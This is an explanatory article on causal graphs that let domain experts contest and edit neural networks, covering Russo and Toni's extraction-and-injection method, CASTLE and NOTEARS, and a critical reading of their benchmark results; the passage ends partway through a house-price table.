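# Causal graphs that let domain experts contest and correct neural networks

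## What a causal graph can say about a neural network

A neural network learns from examples to make predictions from measurements. It can predict well while relying on relationships that a specialist would reject. One family of methods tries to let domain experts, such as physicians or credit analysts, correct these relationships. It shows the relationships as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects. The experts can object to an arrow, and the modellers then change the network to match the corrected graph.

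A lender who wants to know whether an applicant can afford a loan may use a neural network to predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (2023), Russo and Toni computed a causal graph from such a network, using the public Adult Income dataset, and the graph had arrows running from income to age and to sex. A credit analyst would reject both arrows, since a change in income can't change a person's age or sex. Age and income are correlated in the data, but if one influences the other, age influences income. These errors would also give the analyst less reason to trust the graph on pairs of variables that common sense can't settle. She would want to delete the arrows, refit the network so that it can no longer use those relationships, and check whether its predictions get worse.

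### Arrows, equations and interventions

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and each arrow (or edge) runs from a direct cause to its effect. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) uses Asia, a small standard model of lung disease, as a worked example. Four of its variables are whether a patient smokes, has bronchitis, has lung cancer, and is short of breath. In a slightly simplified version of the graph, smoking has an arrow into each disease, and each disease has an arrow into breathlessness. Smoking is then a parent of bronchitis and lung cancer, and breathlessness is a child of both diseases. Smoking is not a parent of breathlessness, because in this graph it causes breathlessness only through the diseases.

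The example graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because no chain of arrows returns to its start. Most of the methods require a DAG, which leaves out feedback. For instance, breathlessness may lead a patient to give up smoking, and a modeller who wants to include that effect has to split smoking into two variables, last year's and this year's.

A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its parents and a noise term:

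- smoking = u₁
- bronchitis = f₂(smoking, u₂)
- lung cancer = f₃(smoking, u₃)
- breathlessness = f₄(bronchitis, lung cancer, u₄)

The noise terms u₁ to u₄ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as air pollution or inherited susceptibility. The graph fixes which variables may appear on the right-hand side of each equation, but not the form of the functions. An arrow means only that one variable may directly influence another. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules out that direct influence.

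An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the SCM, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant, and in the graph it means removing every arrow into that variable. Interventions have their own notation, such as do(bronchitis = yes), because setting a variable and observing it can give different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all patients smoke, that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Two thirds of the patients with bronchitis are then smokers, and 7% of patients with bronchitis have lung cancer, compared with 4.3% of those without it. If a physician could instead decide who got bronchitis, regardless of whether they smoked, smokers would make up half of each group and the cancer rate would be 5.5% in both.

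So bronchitis is a useful sign of lung cancer but has no effect on it. A network that is given a patient's bronchitis status but not her smoking history will predict better by using that sign, which is fine if prediction is the only goal. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the model to decide how to intervene. De Felice and colleagues describe a model that treats both "cough" and "smoker" as direct causes of a lung cancer diagnosis, which could lead someone to conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk.

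The same paper follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in ranking causal questions on three levels. Observational questions are about what to expect of one variable after seeing the value of another. Interventional questions are about what would happen if we set that other variable ourselves. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a refused borrower would have got the loan if she had worked a longer week. Standard machine-learning models can generally handle only observational questions.

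### What a feed-forward network computes

In a feed-forward network, numbers move in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each input is one measurement, such as age, years of education or hours worked per week. Unit j in the first hidden layer multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight θᵢⱼ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ, which gives hⱼ = σ(θ₁ⱼx₁ + θ₂ⱼx₂ + …). Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces the prediction.

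Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's predictions and the correct answers. Ordinary training has no term that favours causes of the target over its effects or over variables that are merely correlated with it. Suppose a network predicts a borrower's income, and her savings result from that income and predict it well. The weights on savings will grow, even though savings are a child of income in the causal graph. Russo and Toni want a network to rely more on the target's parents because, as the equations above show, changing a parent will change the target, while changing a child need not.

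A modeller can also use the weights to control which inputs affect the output. If every weight leading out of an input is zero, that input cannot affect the output. To enforce a missing arrow, the modeller can set the corresponding weights to zero and hold them there while the rest of the network adjusts. Changing a network so that it uses only the relationships a given graph allows is called injection. Reading relationships out of a network is harder, because one input typically feeds many hidden units and each of those mixes it with all the other inputs.

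### Three graphs under one name

Researchers use "the causal graph" to mean at least three different things, and much confusion about whether a network's graph is "wrong" comes from mixing them up.

A physician who draws the smoking graph is claiming that bronchitis would become rarer if people stopped smoking. This is a claim about the world, and whether it is true does not depend on what any network computes.

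Data alone show only which variables vary together, and which stop doing so once a third variable is known. Causal discovery tries to infer a graph from these patterns, which is difficult because dependence has no direction. If age helps predict income, then income also helps predict age. Some patterns do fix a direction, and Russo describes one in a summary of his doctoral work for the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023), edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues. If two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is known, an algorithm can infer that both have arrows into the third.

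In the Asia model, neither tuberculosis nor lung cancer makes the other more likely, but both cause abnormal chest X-rays. Among patients with an abnormal X-ray, ruling out tuberculosis therefore makes lung cancer more probable. Many other patterns fit several graphs equally well. For example, a chain from smoking through bronchitis to breathlessness implies the same independences as the chain with both arrows reversed. As De Felice and colleagues note, observational data alone generally cannot identify a single DAG.

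A network's own computation is also a causal process. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the internal workings of a language model as an SCM. The input text serves as the outside conditions, and every internal value is a variable computed from earlier ones. The researcher intervenes by overwriting a value and recomputing the values that depend on it. Unlike an epidemiologist, she knows the whole causal model, down to single weights, and can run as many interventions as she likes.

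A neural network's parameters are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and few correspond to anything with a name. Even clean interventions can mislead. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, later layers often compensated, and in the middle of the network they made up about 70% of the lost effect. A small change in the output was therefore poor evidence that the disabled layer had not been contributing. McGrath and colleagues also state that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

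The same idea yields a simple measurement for smaller networks. *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI* (2021) describes how researchers map a network onto an SCM and estimate the average causal effect of an input on the output, which is how far the prediction moves on average when they hold the input at a chosen value. For the loan network, this measures the effect of typing a different age into the application form, not the effect of growing older on anyone's earnings.

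The arrow from income to age doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. In an ordinary network that takes age as an input and returns income, the computation runs only from age to income, so this arrow could not arise. Russo and Toni's network also reconstructs each input from the other variables, including income. Their method then compares the weights in the two directions and draws the arrow in the direction where they are larger. An arrow from income to age therefore means that income had larger weights in reconstructing age than age had in predicting income. These are fitted weights, which the training procedure has pushed towards an acyclic pattern.

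It is useful to call such a diagram the extracted graph, to distinguish it from the expert graph that specialists supply or approve. When the analyst objects to the arrow, she is saying that the extracted graph does not match the world and that she wants the network to change, even if the arrow was calculated correctly.

### Transparency without reliability

A user can understand a model's causal structure even when that structure is wrong. Termine and Primiero, in *Causality Problems in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore treat causal opacity and causal reliability as distinct problems, and De Felice and colleagues adopt the distinction. A model is causally transparent to a user if she can understand the causal structure of its decision process. It is causally reliable with respect to some phenomenon if that structure agrees with the causal mechanisms behind the phenomenon.

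De Felice and colleagues show how a transparent model can be unreliable, using a model that classifies handwritten digits in coloured images as even or odd. The model first identifies the number and the colour, both of which a person can understand, and computes its answer from them. It is transparent because anyone can draw its decision process, with one arrow from number to parity and another from colour to parity. But it is unreliable because a digit's colour has no bearing on whether the digit is even or odd.

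A network can easily acquire such an arrow. In one experiment, De Felice and colleagues coloured all the odd training digits green and the even ones red or blue, so colour perfectly predicted parity. In the test images they made the even digits green instead, so a classifier that relied only on colour would get every answer wrong.

A network could also, in principle, be reliable without being transparent, because its computation might follow the right structure in a form that nobody can read. Transparency comes in degrees, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines it relative to a person, as the extent to which she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of a system's outcomes. For example, someone can understand that turning a switch raises the volume in proportion without knowing the mechanism that connects them. By the same standard, a graph of fourteen variables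 might make a loan model fairly transparent to a credit analyst without helping an applicant understand it.

### Who contests, and what they can change

Somebody can spot the colour arrow in the transparent digit model and complain, which they could not do with an opaque model that had the same fault. For the complaint to have an effect, the model must also be contestable, meaning that people's challenges to its outputs or reasoning can change them. A lender that publishes its model's graph but ignores every reply has made the model transparent but not contestable.

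The person contesting a neural network might be someone affected by its decision, such as a refused applicant, or an expert who builds the model, checks it or uses it at work. European data-protection law gives affected people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Russo and Toni acknowledge that contestability can seem reserved for those people, but they design their method for technical experts because they think the form of a challenge should suit whoever is making it. An expert can work with a detailed graph, while an applicant will often need an explanation in lay terms.

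The applicant and the expert also want different things changed. The applicant wants her own decision reversed, and her grounds may have nothing to do with causal structure. If the lender recorded her working hours wrongly, for example, the refusal could be mistaken even if the graph is correct. The expert's correction changes the model for every future applicant. Their judgements can also conflict, as when an analyst approves an arrow from age to income but an applicant objects to the lender using her age at all. Experts disagree among themselves too. Russo's summary in the handbook attributes disputes over causal models to incomplete or multiple datasets, different choices of variables and differences of judgement.

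Researchers have taken four positions on where to apply the causal graph and how it should constrain the network. *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (2023) distinguishes restricting which inputs the network may use for each variable from specifying the effects those inputs should have. Other researchers use the graph to connect human concepts inside the model, or to edit a trained network. For all four approaches, researchers dispute whether anyone can tell which graph is right and whether following it makes predictions more robust or decisions more accountable.

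## How experts edit the graph a network has learned

If a regression model of loan repayment predicts that people with higher savings are less likely to repay, a statistician knows that something has gone wrong. Russo, in *Argumentation for Interactive Causal Discovery*, points out that statisticians have always judged models partly by whether the results make sense, for instance by checking the direction of the weights. Modellers often can't do this with neural networks, because they can't see which relationships lie behind a prediction. This is a particular problem for high-stakes decisions such as granting credit or parole, and some critics want to stop using opaque models for them. Russo adds that such decisions should rest only on causal relationships.

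Russo and Toni presented a way to restore the check at the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). A credit analyst can't assess thousands of weights, but she can say whether education might influence occupation, and a causal graph shows the network's relationships in a form she can judge. She rarely has a complete graph of her own. The Adult Income data, for example, has fifteen variables, which allow 210 possible arrows, and she may have firm views on only a few dozen. Russo and Toni say that other methods for building causal knowledge into networks need the whole causal model in advance. With their method, the analyst starts from an extracted graph, so she can object to the arrows she knows are wrong and leave the rest to the data.

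Injection then makes her objections binding, because Russo and Toni guarantee that the network will use only the direct relationships in the corrected graph. An explanation computed from a finished model, by contrast, only approximates the model and leaves its faults in place. Russo and Toni's tests also suggest that the constraint usually reduces accuracy very little, and if so, a lender has few reasons to refuse it.

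### One sub-network for each variable

The method starts from a network design that Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar introduced in *CASTLE* (2020), short for "causal structure learning". An ordinary network for the Adult data would take fourteen features and predict one target, income. CASTLE trains fifteen sub-networks together, one for each variable, and each predicts its own variable from the other fourteen. The age sub-network, for example, predicts age from income, education and the other variables. CASTLE holds the first-layer weights from each sub-network's own variable at zero, so that the sub-network can't copy its answer from the input.

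Each sub-network has its own first layer and output weights, but all fifteen share the hidden layers in between. The first layer determines which variables its sub-network uses. The shared layers have to learn patterns that serve many predictions, which can help when variables share parents. For example, if education influences both occupation and income, learning to predict occupation may also improve the prediction of income.

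Training minimises a single loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × (reconstruction error + acyclicity penalty + β × sparsity penalty)

The prediction error measures how far the network's predictions of the target are from the correct values. The reconstruction error is the squared error of all the sub-networks, including the target's, so the target counts twice. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the first-layer weights, which shrinks weights that do little to reduce the error. The acyclicity penalty grows with the strength of any chains of arrows that return to their start. The constants λ and β set how much these terms count. Kyono and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and tuned β for each dataset.

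Kyono and colleagues aimed to improve prediction on new data from the same source. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the full loss gave a test error of 0.123. The error rose to 0.162 without the acyclicity penalty, 0.174 without the sparsity penalty and 0.226 without reconstruction. The full loss also did best on every other task in that comparison. In simulations with a known true graph, the network gave larger weights to the target's parents than to its children.

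But the network will use a child if the child predicts much better. For example, Kyono and colleagues describe a child that is a one-to-one function of the target, so a network can use it to predict the target almost perfectly. They accept that the learned graph may then differ from the true one, because their goal is prediction, not causal discovery. Russo and Toni therefore show experts a graph that CASTLE's designers never offered as a reliable account of causes, which is one reason it needs expert review.

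### A penalty that is zero only without cycles

CASTLE takes its acyclicity penalty from NOTEARS, a causal discovery method that Zheng, Aragam and colleagues described in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018). Earlier methods searched through possible graphs, whose number grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Five variables allow 29,281 DAGs, and fourteen allow more than 10³⁶ (Waxman, Butler and Djurić, *DAGMA-DCE*, 2024). Zheng and colleagues replaced the search with a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training methods can reduce it step by step.

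The formula takes a table W, in which the entry wᵢₖ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable k. For n variables, the penalty is

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − n

Here ∘ means that each entry is multiplied by itself, which gives a table A of squared strengths. The exponential of A is the series I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries.

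Multiplying A by itself adds up routes through the graph. Each two-step route from age to income, such as the one through education, adds the product of the squared strengths along it to the entry of A² for age and income. The diagonal entries of A² cover two-step routes from a variable back to itself, and those of A³ cover three-step ones. The formula subtracts n, the trace of I, which leaves a weighted total of all the routes that return to their start.

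A DAG has no such routes, so its penalty is zero. Conversely, squared strengths are never negative, so the penalty can be zero only if every term is zero, and then no route returns to its start. The squaring is necessary in models whose weights can be positive or negative. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction from Electronic Health Records* (2025), which applies a nonlinear version of NOTEARS to patient data, notes that positive and negative entries could otherwise cancel and hide a cycle.

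Suppose the arrow from age to income has strength 0.5, the arrow from income to age has strength 0.13, and there are no other arrows. The penalty is then about 0.25 × 0.0169, or 0.0042, and it falls to zero if either arrow disappears. Its slope is about four times as steep for the weaker arrow as for the stronger one. Other things being equal, training therefore shrinks the weaker arrow faster, but the formula doesn't ensure that the stronger one points from cause to effect.

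CASTLE applies the penalty less strictly than NOTEARS does. In NOTEARS, Zheng and colleagues strengthen the penalty until h is close to zero, with a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸, and then set the remaining small weights to exactly zero. CASTLE adds h² to the loss with a fixed weight. In the example, squaring turns 0.0042 into 0.000018, which is too small to push the weaker arrow to zero. When Russo and Toni drew a graph from CASTLE's weights on the Adult data without any further rule, it had all 210 possible arrows, one in each direction between every pair of variables.

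### From weights to arrows

To get a graph that someone can read, Russo and Toni first condense each bundle of first-layer weights into one number. Let θᵢⱼₖ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j in the sub-network that predicts variable k. The strength of the arrow from i to k is

wᵢₖ = √(θᵢ₁ₖ² + θᵢ₂ₖ² + θᵢ₃ₖ² + …)

For example, a network might have only two units in its first hidden layer. If age has weights of 0.3 and 0.4 in the income sub-network, the arrow from age to income has strength √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If income has weights of 0.05 and 0.12 in the age sub-network, the reverse arrow has strength 0.13. Before training, the modeller rescales every variable to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because otherwise the weights would depend on whether income was recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars.

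An arrow from i to k enters the extracted graph if wᵢₖ is larger than both wₖᵢ and a threshold τ. In the example, a τ of 0.08 gives an arrow from age to income but none from income to age, and a τ of 0.6 gives no arrow between them. The experts first see the graph with τ at zero, and they can raise τ to hide weaker relationships. For the Adult data, Russo and Toni chose a τ of 0.08, which gave a graph with 46 arrows.

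This rule never draws arrows in both directions between two variables, but it can still produce a longer cycle. Suppose the network gives these strengths:

| Pair | Forward arrow | Reverse arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Education → occupation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Occupation → weekly hours | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weekly hours → education | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each forward arrow is stronger than its reverse and passes a threshold of 0.08, so the extracted graph contains a cycle from education to occupation to weekly hours and back to education. It is therefore not a DAG, although Russo and Toni describe the output of their rule as one. The penalty does not rule out this cycle. For these strengths h is about 0.015, and its square adds only about 0.0002 to the loss. Training would keep the cycle if the three arrows improved the network's predictions by slightly more than that.

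Raising the threshold would not help here, because the three arrows are equally strong and would all be removed at once. The network can still make predictions despite the cycle, since each sub-network works from recorded values of the other variables. But an expert can't read the graph as an order of causes. The modeller has to check for cycles separately and let the expert decide which arrow to remove.

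### Large weights with small effects

The strength of an arrow measures only the first-layer weights, and later layers can amplify or cancel what the first layer passes on. Suppose the hidden units in the example use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and receive only age. For a positive standardised age x, the first unit gives 0.3x and the second gives 0.4x. If the output adds four times the first and subtracts three times the second, the result is 1.2x − 1.2x, which is zero. For a negative x, both units give zero, so the result is again zero. Age then has no effect on the prediction, even though its arrow has a strength of 0.5.

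Waxman and colleagues prove that the mismatch has no limit. If a network's hidden units use a smooth S-shaped function, an input can have arbitrarily small first-layer weights and an arbitrarily large effect. They concede that training may rarely produce such extreme networks. They also show that a ReLU network can compute the same function with first-layer weights of any size. Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by ten multiplies its output by ten, so dividing the next layer's weights by ten cancels the change.

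This affects the direction of arrows as well as their strength, because wᵢₖ and wₖᵢ come from different sub-networks. In the ReLU network that Kyono and colleagues define, multiplying all the first-layer weights of the age sub-network by five and dividing its output weights by five would leave every prediction unchanged. But the strength of the arrow from income to age would rise from 0.13 to 0.65, exceeding the 0.5 of the arrow from age to income, and the direction in the extracted graph would reverse. An arrow from income to age may therefore reflect the scale of two sets of weights rather than a difference in how strongly the two variables depend on each other.

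The sparsity penalty discourages large first-layer weights, so training wouldn't normally leave them five times larger than they need to be, but the penalty does not put the sub-networks on a common scale. The acyclicity penalty has the same weakness. As *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes, the nonlinear form of NOTEARS imposes acyclicity through the first-layer weights alone. Dividing those weights by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten would shrink the penalty on a two-way arrow ten-thousandfold without changing any predictions.

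Waxman and colleagues simulated ten variables with known linear effects and applied DAGMA, a later relative of NOTEARS that also reads its graph from first-layer weights. DAGMA recovered all the true arrows and added only one false one. But the weights did not match the sizes of the effects, and it was hard to predict which effects they would overstate. In that test, an expert could have trusted the arrows but not their relative strengths, which Russo and Toni use to choose directions and apply the threshold.

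Waxman and colleagues propose directly measuring how much the prediction of one variable changes when another changes slightly, and taking the root mean square over the data. This measure is zero in the cancelling example, and rescaling the layers does not change it. It would also let an expert interpret the threshold, which she cannot do with a first-layer weight of 0.08. She could ask the modeller to ignore any variable whose small changes move the prediction by less than a stated amount.

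### Deleting arrows and retraining

After the expert returns a corrected graph, Russo and Toni's injection algorithm masks the network. For each arrow from i to k that is missing from the graph, it holds every first-layer weight from i in k's sub-network at zero, which makes wᵢₖ zero too. It trains the remaining weights, including those in the shared layers. In their experiments, training ran for at most 1,000 steps and stopped early if the error on held-out data had not improved for 50 steps. The algorithm can start from a trained network or from random weights.

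The expert doesn't have to supply a complete graph. She can give a partial graph, which works as a set of prohibitions:

| Arrows between A and B in the partial graph | What the network may use |
|---|---|
| None | Neither variable as a direct input when predicting the other |
| From A to B only | A when predicting B |
| In both directions | Either variable when predicting the other |
| The expert has no view on the pair | Either variable when predicting the other |

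A two-way arrow in a partial graph means that the expert leaves the direction open, not that the two variables cause each other. The sizes of the trained weights then determine which arrow appears in the extracted graph.

Russo and Toni wrote a partial graph of this kind for the Adult data. They assumed that nothing in the data causes race, sex, age or native country, and that income causes none of the other variables. In their graph, capital gains and losses can affect only income, and occupation and weekly hours cannot affect education, marital status, relationship or a demographic index. These assumptions rule out 94 of the 210 possible arrows, leaving 116. Russo and Toni admit that some of the assumptions are debatable, since a higher income could well lead to larger capital gains, and they use them only to illustrate the procedure.

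An expert can give such a graph before training, or she can wait to see what the network has learned. The contesting algorithm handles the second case as a loop:

1. The algorithm extracts a graph from the current weights.
2. The experts change the threshold, edit particular arrows, or accept the graph as it is.
3. If they have changed the graph, the algorithm injects the new version, retrains the network and returns to the first step.
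4. If they accept the graph, the loop ends and returns both the graph and the network.

In the demonstration on the Adult data, Russo and Toni acted as the experts themselves, using assumptions that a lay reader could follow. They removed the arrows into race, sex, age and native country, which reduced the graph from 46 arrows to 30.

An expert may overlook that deleting an arrow doesn't reverse it. The rule draws at most one arrow per pair, so an extracted graph with an arrow from income to age has none from age to income. If the analyst only deletes the wrong arrow, injection masks both directions, and the income sub-network loses age as a direct input. To say that age influences income, she also has to draw the reverse arrow. Russo and Toni seem to have deleted at least most of the offending arrows outright, because reversing them would have kept the total at 46 instead of reducing it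 to 30.

As Russo and Toni write the algorithm, it injects a graph only when the experts have changed it. If they accept the first graph, they therefore receive a network without masks, which still uses the reverse arrows that the extraction rule left out of the graph. A smaller version of the problem arises later if retraining pushes a permitted arrow below the threshold, because the arrow disappears from the graph but its weights still affect the predictions. The modeller can fix both problems by injecting the accepted graph before using the network.

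### What the masks guarantee

Masking an input in one sub-network cuts it off from that sub-network's prediction. The sub-networks share hidden-layer weights, but each passes its own values through those layers. If the analyst masks age in the income sub-network, the values that age produces in another sub-network never reach the income prediction.

Masking also removes no more than it has to. *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (2019), which extended NOTEARS to neural networks, contains a short proof. If a network's output doesn't depend on an input, replacing that input with zero doesn't change the output. Setting the input's first-layer weights to zero has the same effect. So a masked network can compute every function that an unmasked network of the same size can compute, except those that depend on the forbidden input.

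Injection guarantees that the network won't use an arrow the expert forbids, but not that it will use one the expert requires. Suppose a physician insists on an arrow from smoking to lung cancer. Injection leaves the weights for that arrow free, but training may still reduce them almost to zero if other variables predict lung cancer just as well in the data, and the sparsity penalty makes this more likely. Russo and Toni leave enforcing arrows to future work.

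This limits which mistakes an expert can correct. She can remove a relationship that the network should not have learned, but if the network has missed a real cause, perhaps because few patients in the data smoked, she can only permit the network to use it. Deleting the arrows from competing variables might lead the network to use the missed cause, since it would then have to rely on other variables, but this would be a poor solution if the competing variables were also real causes.

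### Features that stand in for a forbidden one

Russo and Toni note that masking removes direct effects but leaves indirect ones in place. In the Adult data, for example, an analyst who deletes the arrow from sex to income prevents the income sub-network from reading the sex column. But the data also records marital status and each person's relationship to others in the household, which can be "husband". The network can still learn that people with that label, nearly all of whom are men, earn more.

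The relationship feature can restore some of the forbidden information, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that half of the applicants are men, and that 60% of the men and none of the women are husbands. Suppose also that 30% of men and 10% of women earn more than $50,000, and that being a husband makes no further difference. A network that can use sex will predict 30% for men and 10% for women. After the analyst deletes the arrow, the best prediction from the relationship feature alone is 30% for husbands and about 16% for everyone else, since men make up two sevenths of the remaining group. The average prediction is then about 24% for men and 16% for women, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to just under 9.

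In this example, retraining causes the substitution. While the network had sex as an input, the relationship feature added no information and needed no weight. Once the mask removes sex, relationship becomes the best remaining predictor of income, and training increases its weights. Bronchitis similarly becomes a useful predictor of lung cancer when a network has no data on smoking. Deleting one arrow therefore makes the network rely more on another, which the analyst had approved when it mattered less. She can notice the change only if she compares the graphs or effect sizes before and after retraining.

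If she deleted the arrow to say that sex has no direct effect on income, the edited network is consistent with her claim, since sex can still be related to income through other variables. If she meant that predictions should not differ between men and women with the same qualifications, the edit has failed, and she can't tell from the graph alone how much the predictions differ. She would have to compare the predictions for the two groups, which requires keeping the sex column for testing even though the income sub-network is not allowed to use it.

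She can at least use the graph to find likely substitutes. If it shows an arrow from sex to relationship and another from relationship to income, she can trace the route and decide whether to cut it. But a substitute may be correlated with the forbidden variable only because they share a cause. If that cause is missing from the data, even the true graph would have no arrow between the two, and she could miss the substitute. Cutting the route also removes information that may be useful. The relationship feature partly reflects whether a person has a second earner or a dependent child at home, and either may affect how much that person works. If she deletes the feature, the network can instead use marital status, occupation and weekly hours, which all differ on average between men and women but also help to predict income for reasons unrelated to sex.

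## What the tests of the editing method showed

Russo and Toni used four public datasets to measure how much accuracy a model loses when someone, such as a credit analyst, deletes arrows from its causal graph. They also simulated data from known causal graphs to see how many arrows their method could recover. They report that injection improved predictions by up to 2.4 times and made the network's first layer up to seven times smaller. Both results are weaker than these figures suggest, and the largest reliable gain came from a graph that no expert had corrected.

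### Datasets, baseline and scores

Two of the datasets, Adult Income and HELOC, concern lending. For HELOC, which the credit-scoring company FICO released, the network predicts whether an applicant will repay a home equity line of credit. The other two datasets cover house prices in Boston and California. Russo and Toni sampled 20,000 of the 48,842 people in the Adult Income data so that half earned more than $50,000, compared with a quarter in the full data.

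The baseline was CASTLE with every arrow allowed. Russo and Toni trained the baseline and the injected networks on samples ranging from 100 rows to 20,000, where the dataset was large enough. They scored the networks by nested five-fold cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, rotating until each part has been the test set. The nested version splits each training set again, so that a modeller can tune settings without touching the test set. This gave 25 runs for each result.

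For income and repayment, the score is the AUC, or area under the curve. For income, this is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For house prices, the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

Russo and Toni tested three ways of arriving at a graph. In the first, they extracted a graph without supplying any causal knowledge, tried 10 to 15 thresholds for hiding weak arrows, and kept the version that predicted best, choosing the one with fewer arrows in a tie. In the second, which they ran only on the Adult data, they imposed common-sense constraints before training. In the third, also on the Adult data, they started from the automatically chosen graph and removed the arrows that broke those constraints.

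The automatic choice of threshold may inflate the injected networks' scores. Russo and Toni report a single threshold for each dataset, from 0.004 for HELOC to 0.13 for Boston, whereas nested cross-validation would normally choose one for each of the five outer splits. If they picked the threshold using rows that they also tested on, the injected network's score is the best of 10 to 15 attempts, while CASTLE's comes from only one.

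### The gain on the Adult data

These are the average AUCs that Russo and Toni report for the Adult data:

| Training rows | CASTLE, 210 arrows | Automatic graph, 46 arrows | Common-sense constraints, 116 arrows | Contested graph, 30 arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
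| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

At 20,000 rows, CASTLE put 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 14% for the network with the automatic graph. This improvement is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but common sense contributed almost none of it. The network with common-sense constraints stayed within 0.02 of CASTLE throughout, and its advantage was statistically significant only at 2,000 rows.

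This is because none of the 94 arrows that the constraints ruled out pointed into income, so the network could still use all fourteen features to predict it. The automatic graph, by contrast, had arrows from income to age and to sex, which any analyst would reject. These arrows excluded the reverse ones, so the network that scored 0.86 predicted income without directly using age or sex.

Removing inputs can help a network that has too little data, because it leaves fewer accidental patterns to learn. That benefit should shrink as the data grow, but the injected network's lead over CASTLE widened from 0.02 at 100 rows to 0.10 at 20,000. CASTLE could also have matched the injected network by setting the same weights to zero. Its shortfall therefore probably comes from its training, for instance the extra penalties in its loss or the limit of 1,000 steps. Its AUC rose by only 0.01 between 1,000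 rows and 20,000, which is odd given twenty times as much data.

Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, do much better on this task, typically reaching an AUC of about 0.93 on the Adult data. They put about 7% of pairs of high and low earners in the wrong order, half as many as the best injected network. Russo and Toni's balanced sample doesn't explain the difference, because AUC compares high earners with low earners regardless of their proportions. Masking therefore improved a weak network, and a lender can't infer that it would improve a good one.

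Russo and Toni don't report two comparisons that would have helped to explain the gain. The first is injecting a random graph with 46 arrows, which would show whether any thinning of the network has the same effect. The second is restricting the income prediction to a few features chosen by an ordinary statistical test, without a causal graph.

### Contested arrows that could not affect income

The third test is the closest to the method's intended use. After Russo and Toni removed the arrows into race, sex, age and native country, the AUC was the same to two decimal places at all seven sample sizes. They present this as evidence that a network can conform to common sense without losing accuracy.

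The design of the network almost guarantees that result, because only the income sub-network predicts income. Deleting the arrow from income to age changes the inputs of the age sub-network but not those of the income sub-network. The same holds for every arrow into sex, race or native country. Such a deletion can affect the income prediction only during training, through the hidden layers that the sub-networks share. Judging by the identical scores, that effect was negligible.

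A lender who only wants to predict income could discard the other fourteen sub-networks after training. This would also remove the contested arrows, even if no one had objected to them. In this demonstration, the analyst's correction made the diagram more sensible but did not change which facts about an applicant affected her predicted income.

A harder test would contest an arrow into income. The analyst might delete the arrow from household relationship to income, which removes information the network was using, and then measure how much accuracy the network lost. She might also add an arrow from age to income, which the contested graph apparently lacked.

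The claim that the network became seven times smaller has a similar weakness. It compares 210 arrows with 30, counted over all fifteen sub-networks, but at most fourteen arrows can point to income in either network. The extraction rule also accounts for much of the reduction, because it keeps only one arrow per pair of variables and so cuts 210 arrows to 105 before the threshold removes any. In the California data, the rule cut 72 arrows to 36, and the threshold removed only five more.

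### Small losses on HELOC

The HELOC results are better evidence that a much sparser network can predict about as well. The automatic graph kept 85 of 552 arrows, and the AUC fell by no more than 0.01 at any sample size. With 10,000 rows, for example, it fell from 0.80 to 0.79. Russo and Toni suggest that the cut removed some useful relationships, which a modeller could put back.

The published tests found a significant loss at 500, 2,000 and 10,000 rows, and no significant difference at 1,000 and 5,000. These results depend on rounding. The test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the runs vary, and the published results follow exactly from the rounded figures. For example, a fall from 0.79 to 0.78, with standard deviations of 0.01 over 25 runs each, gives the reported value of 3.536, but the unrounded fall could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost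 0.02. The test also treats the 25 runs as independent, although they reuse many of the same rows, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. For a lender, it matters more that the loss was small at every size.

### House prices and the 2.4-fold improvement

The headline figure comes from the California data, where injection had its most erratic results:

| Training rows | CASTLE, mean squared error | Injected network, mean squared error | p-value |
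|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.05 | 2.94 | 0.123 |
| 500 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 0.821 |
| 1,000 | 2.96 | 1.68 | 0.141 |
| 2,000 | 3.86 | 1.71 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 4.91 | 1.51 | 0.027 |
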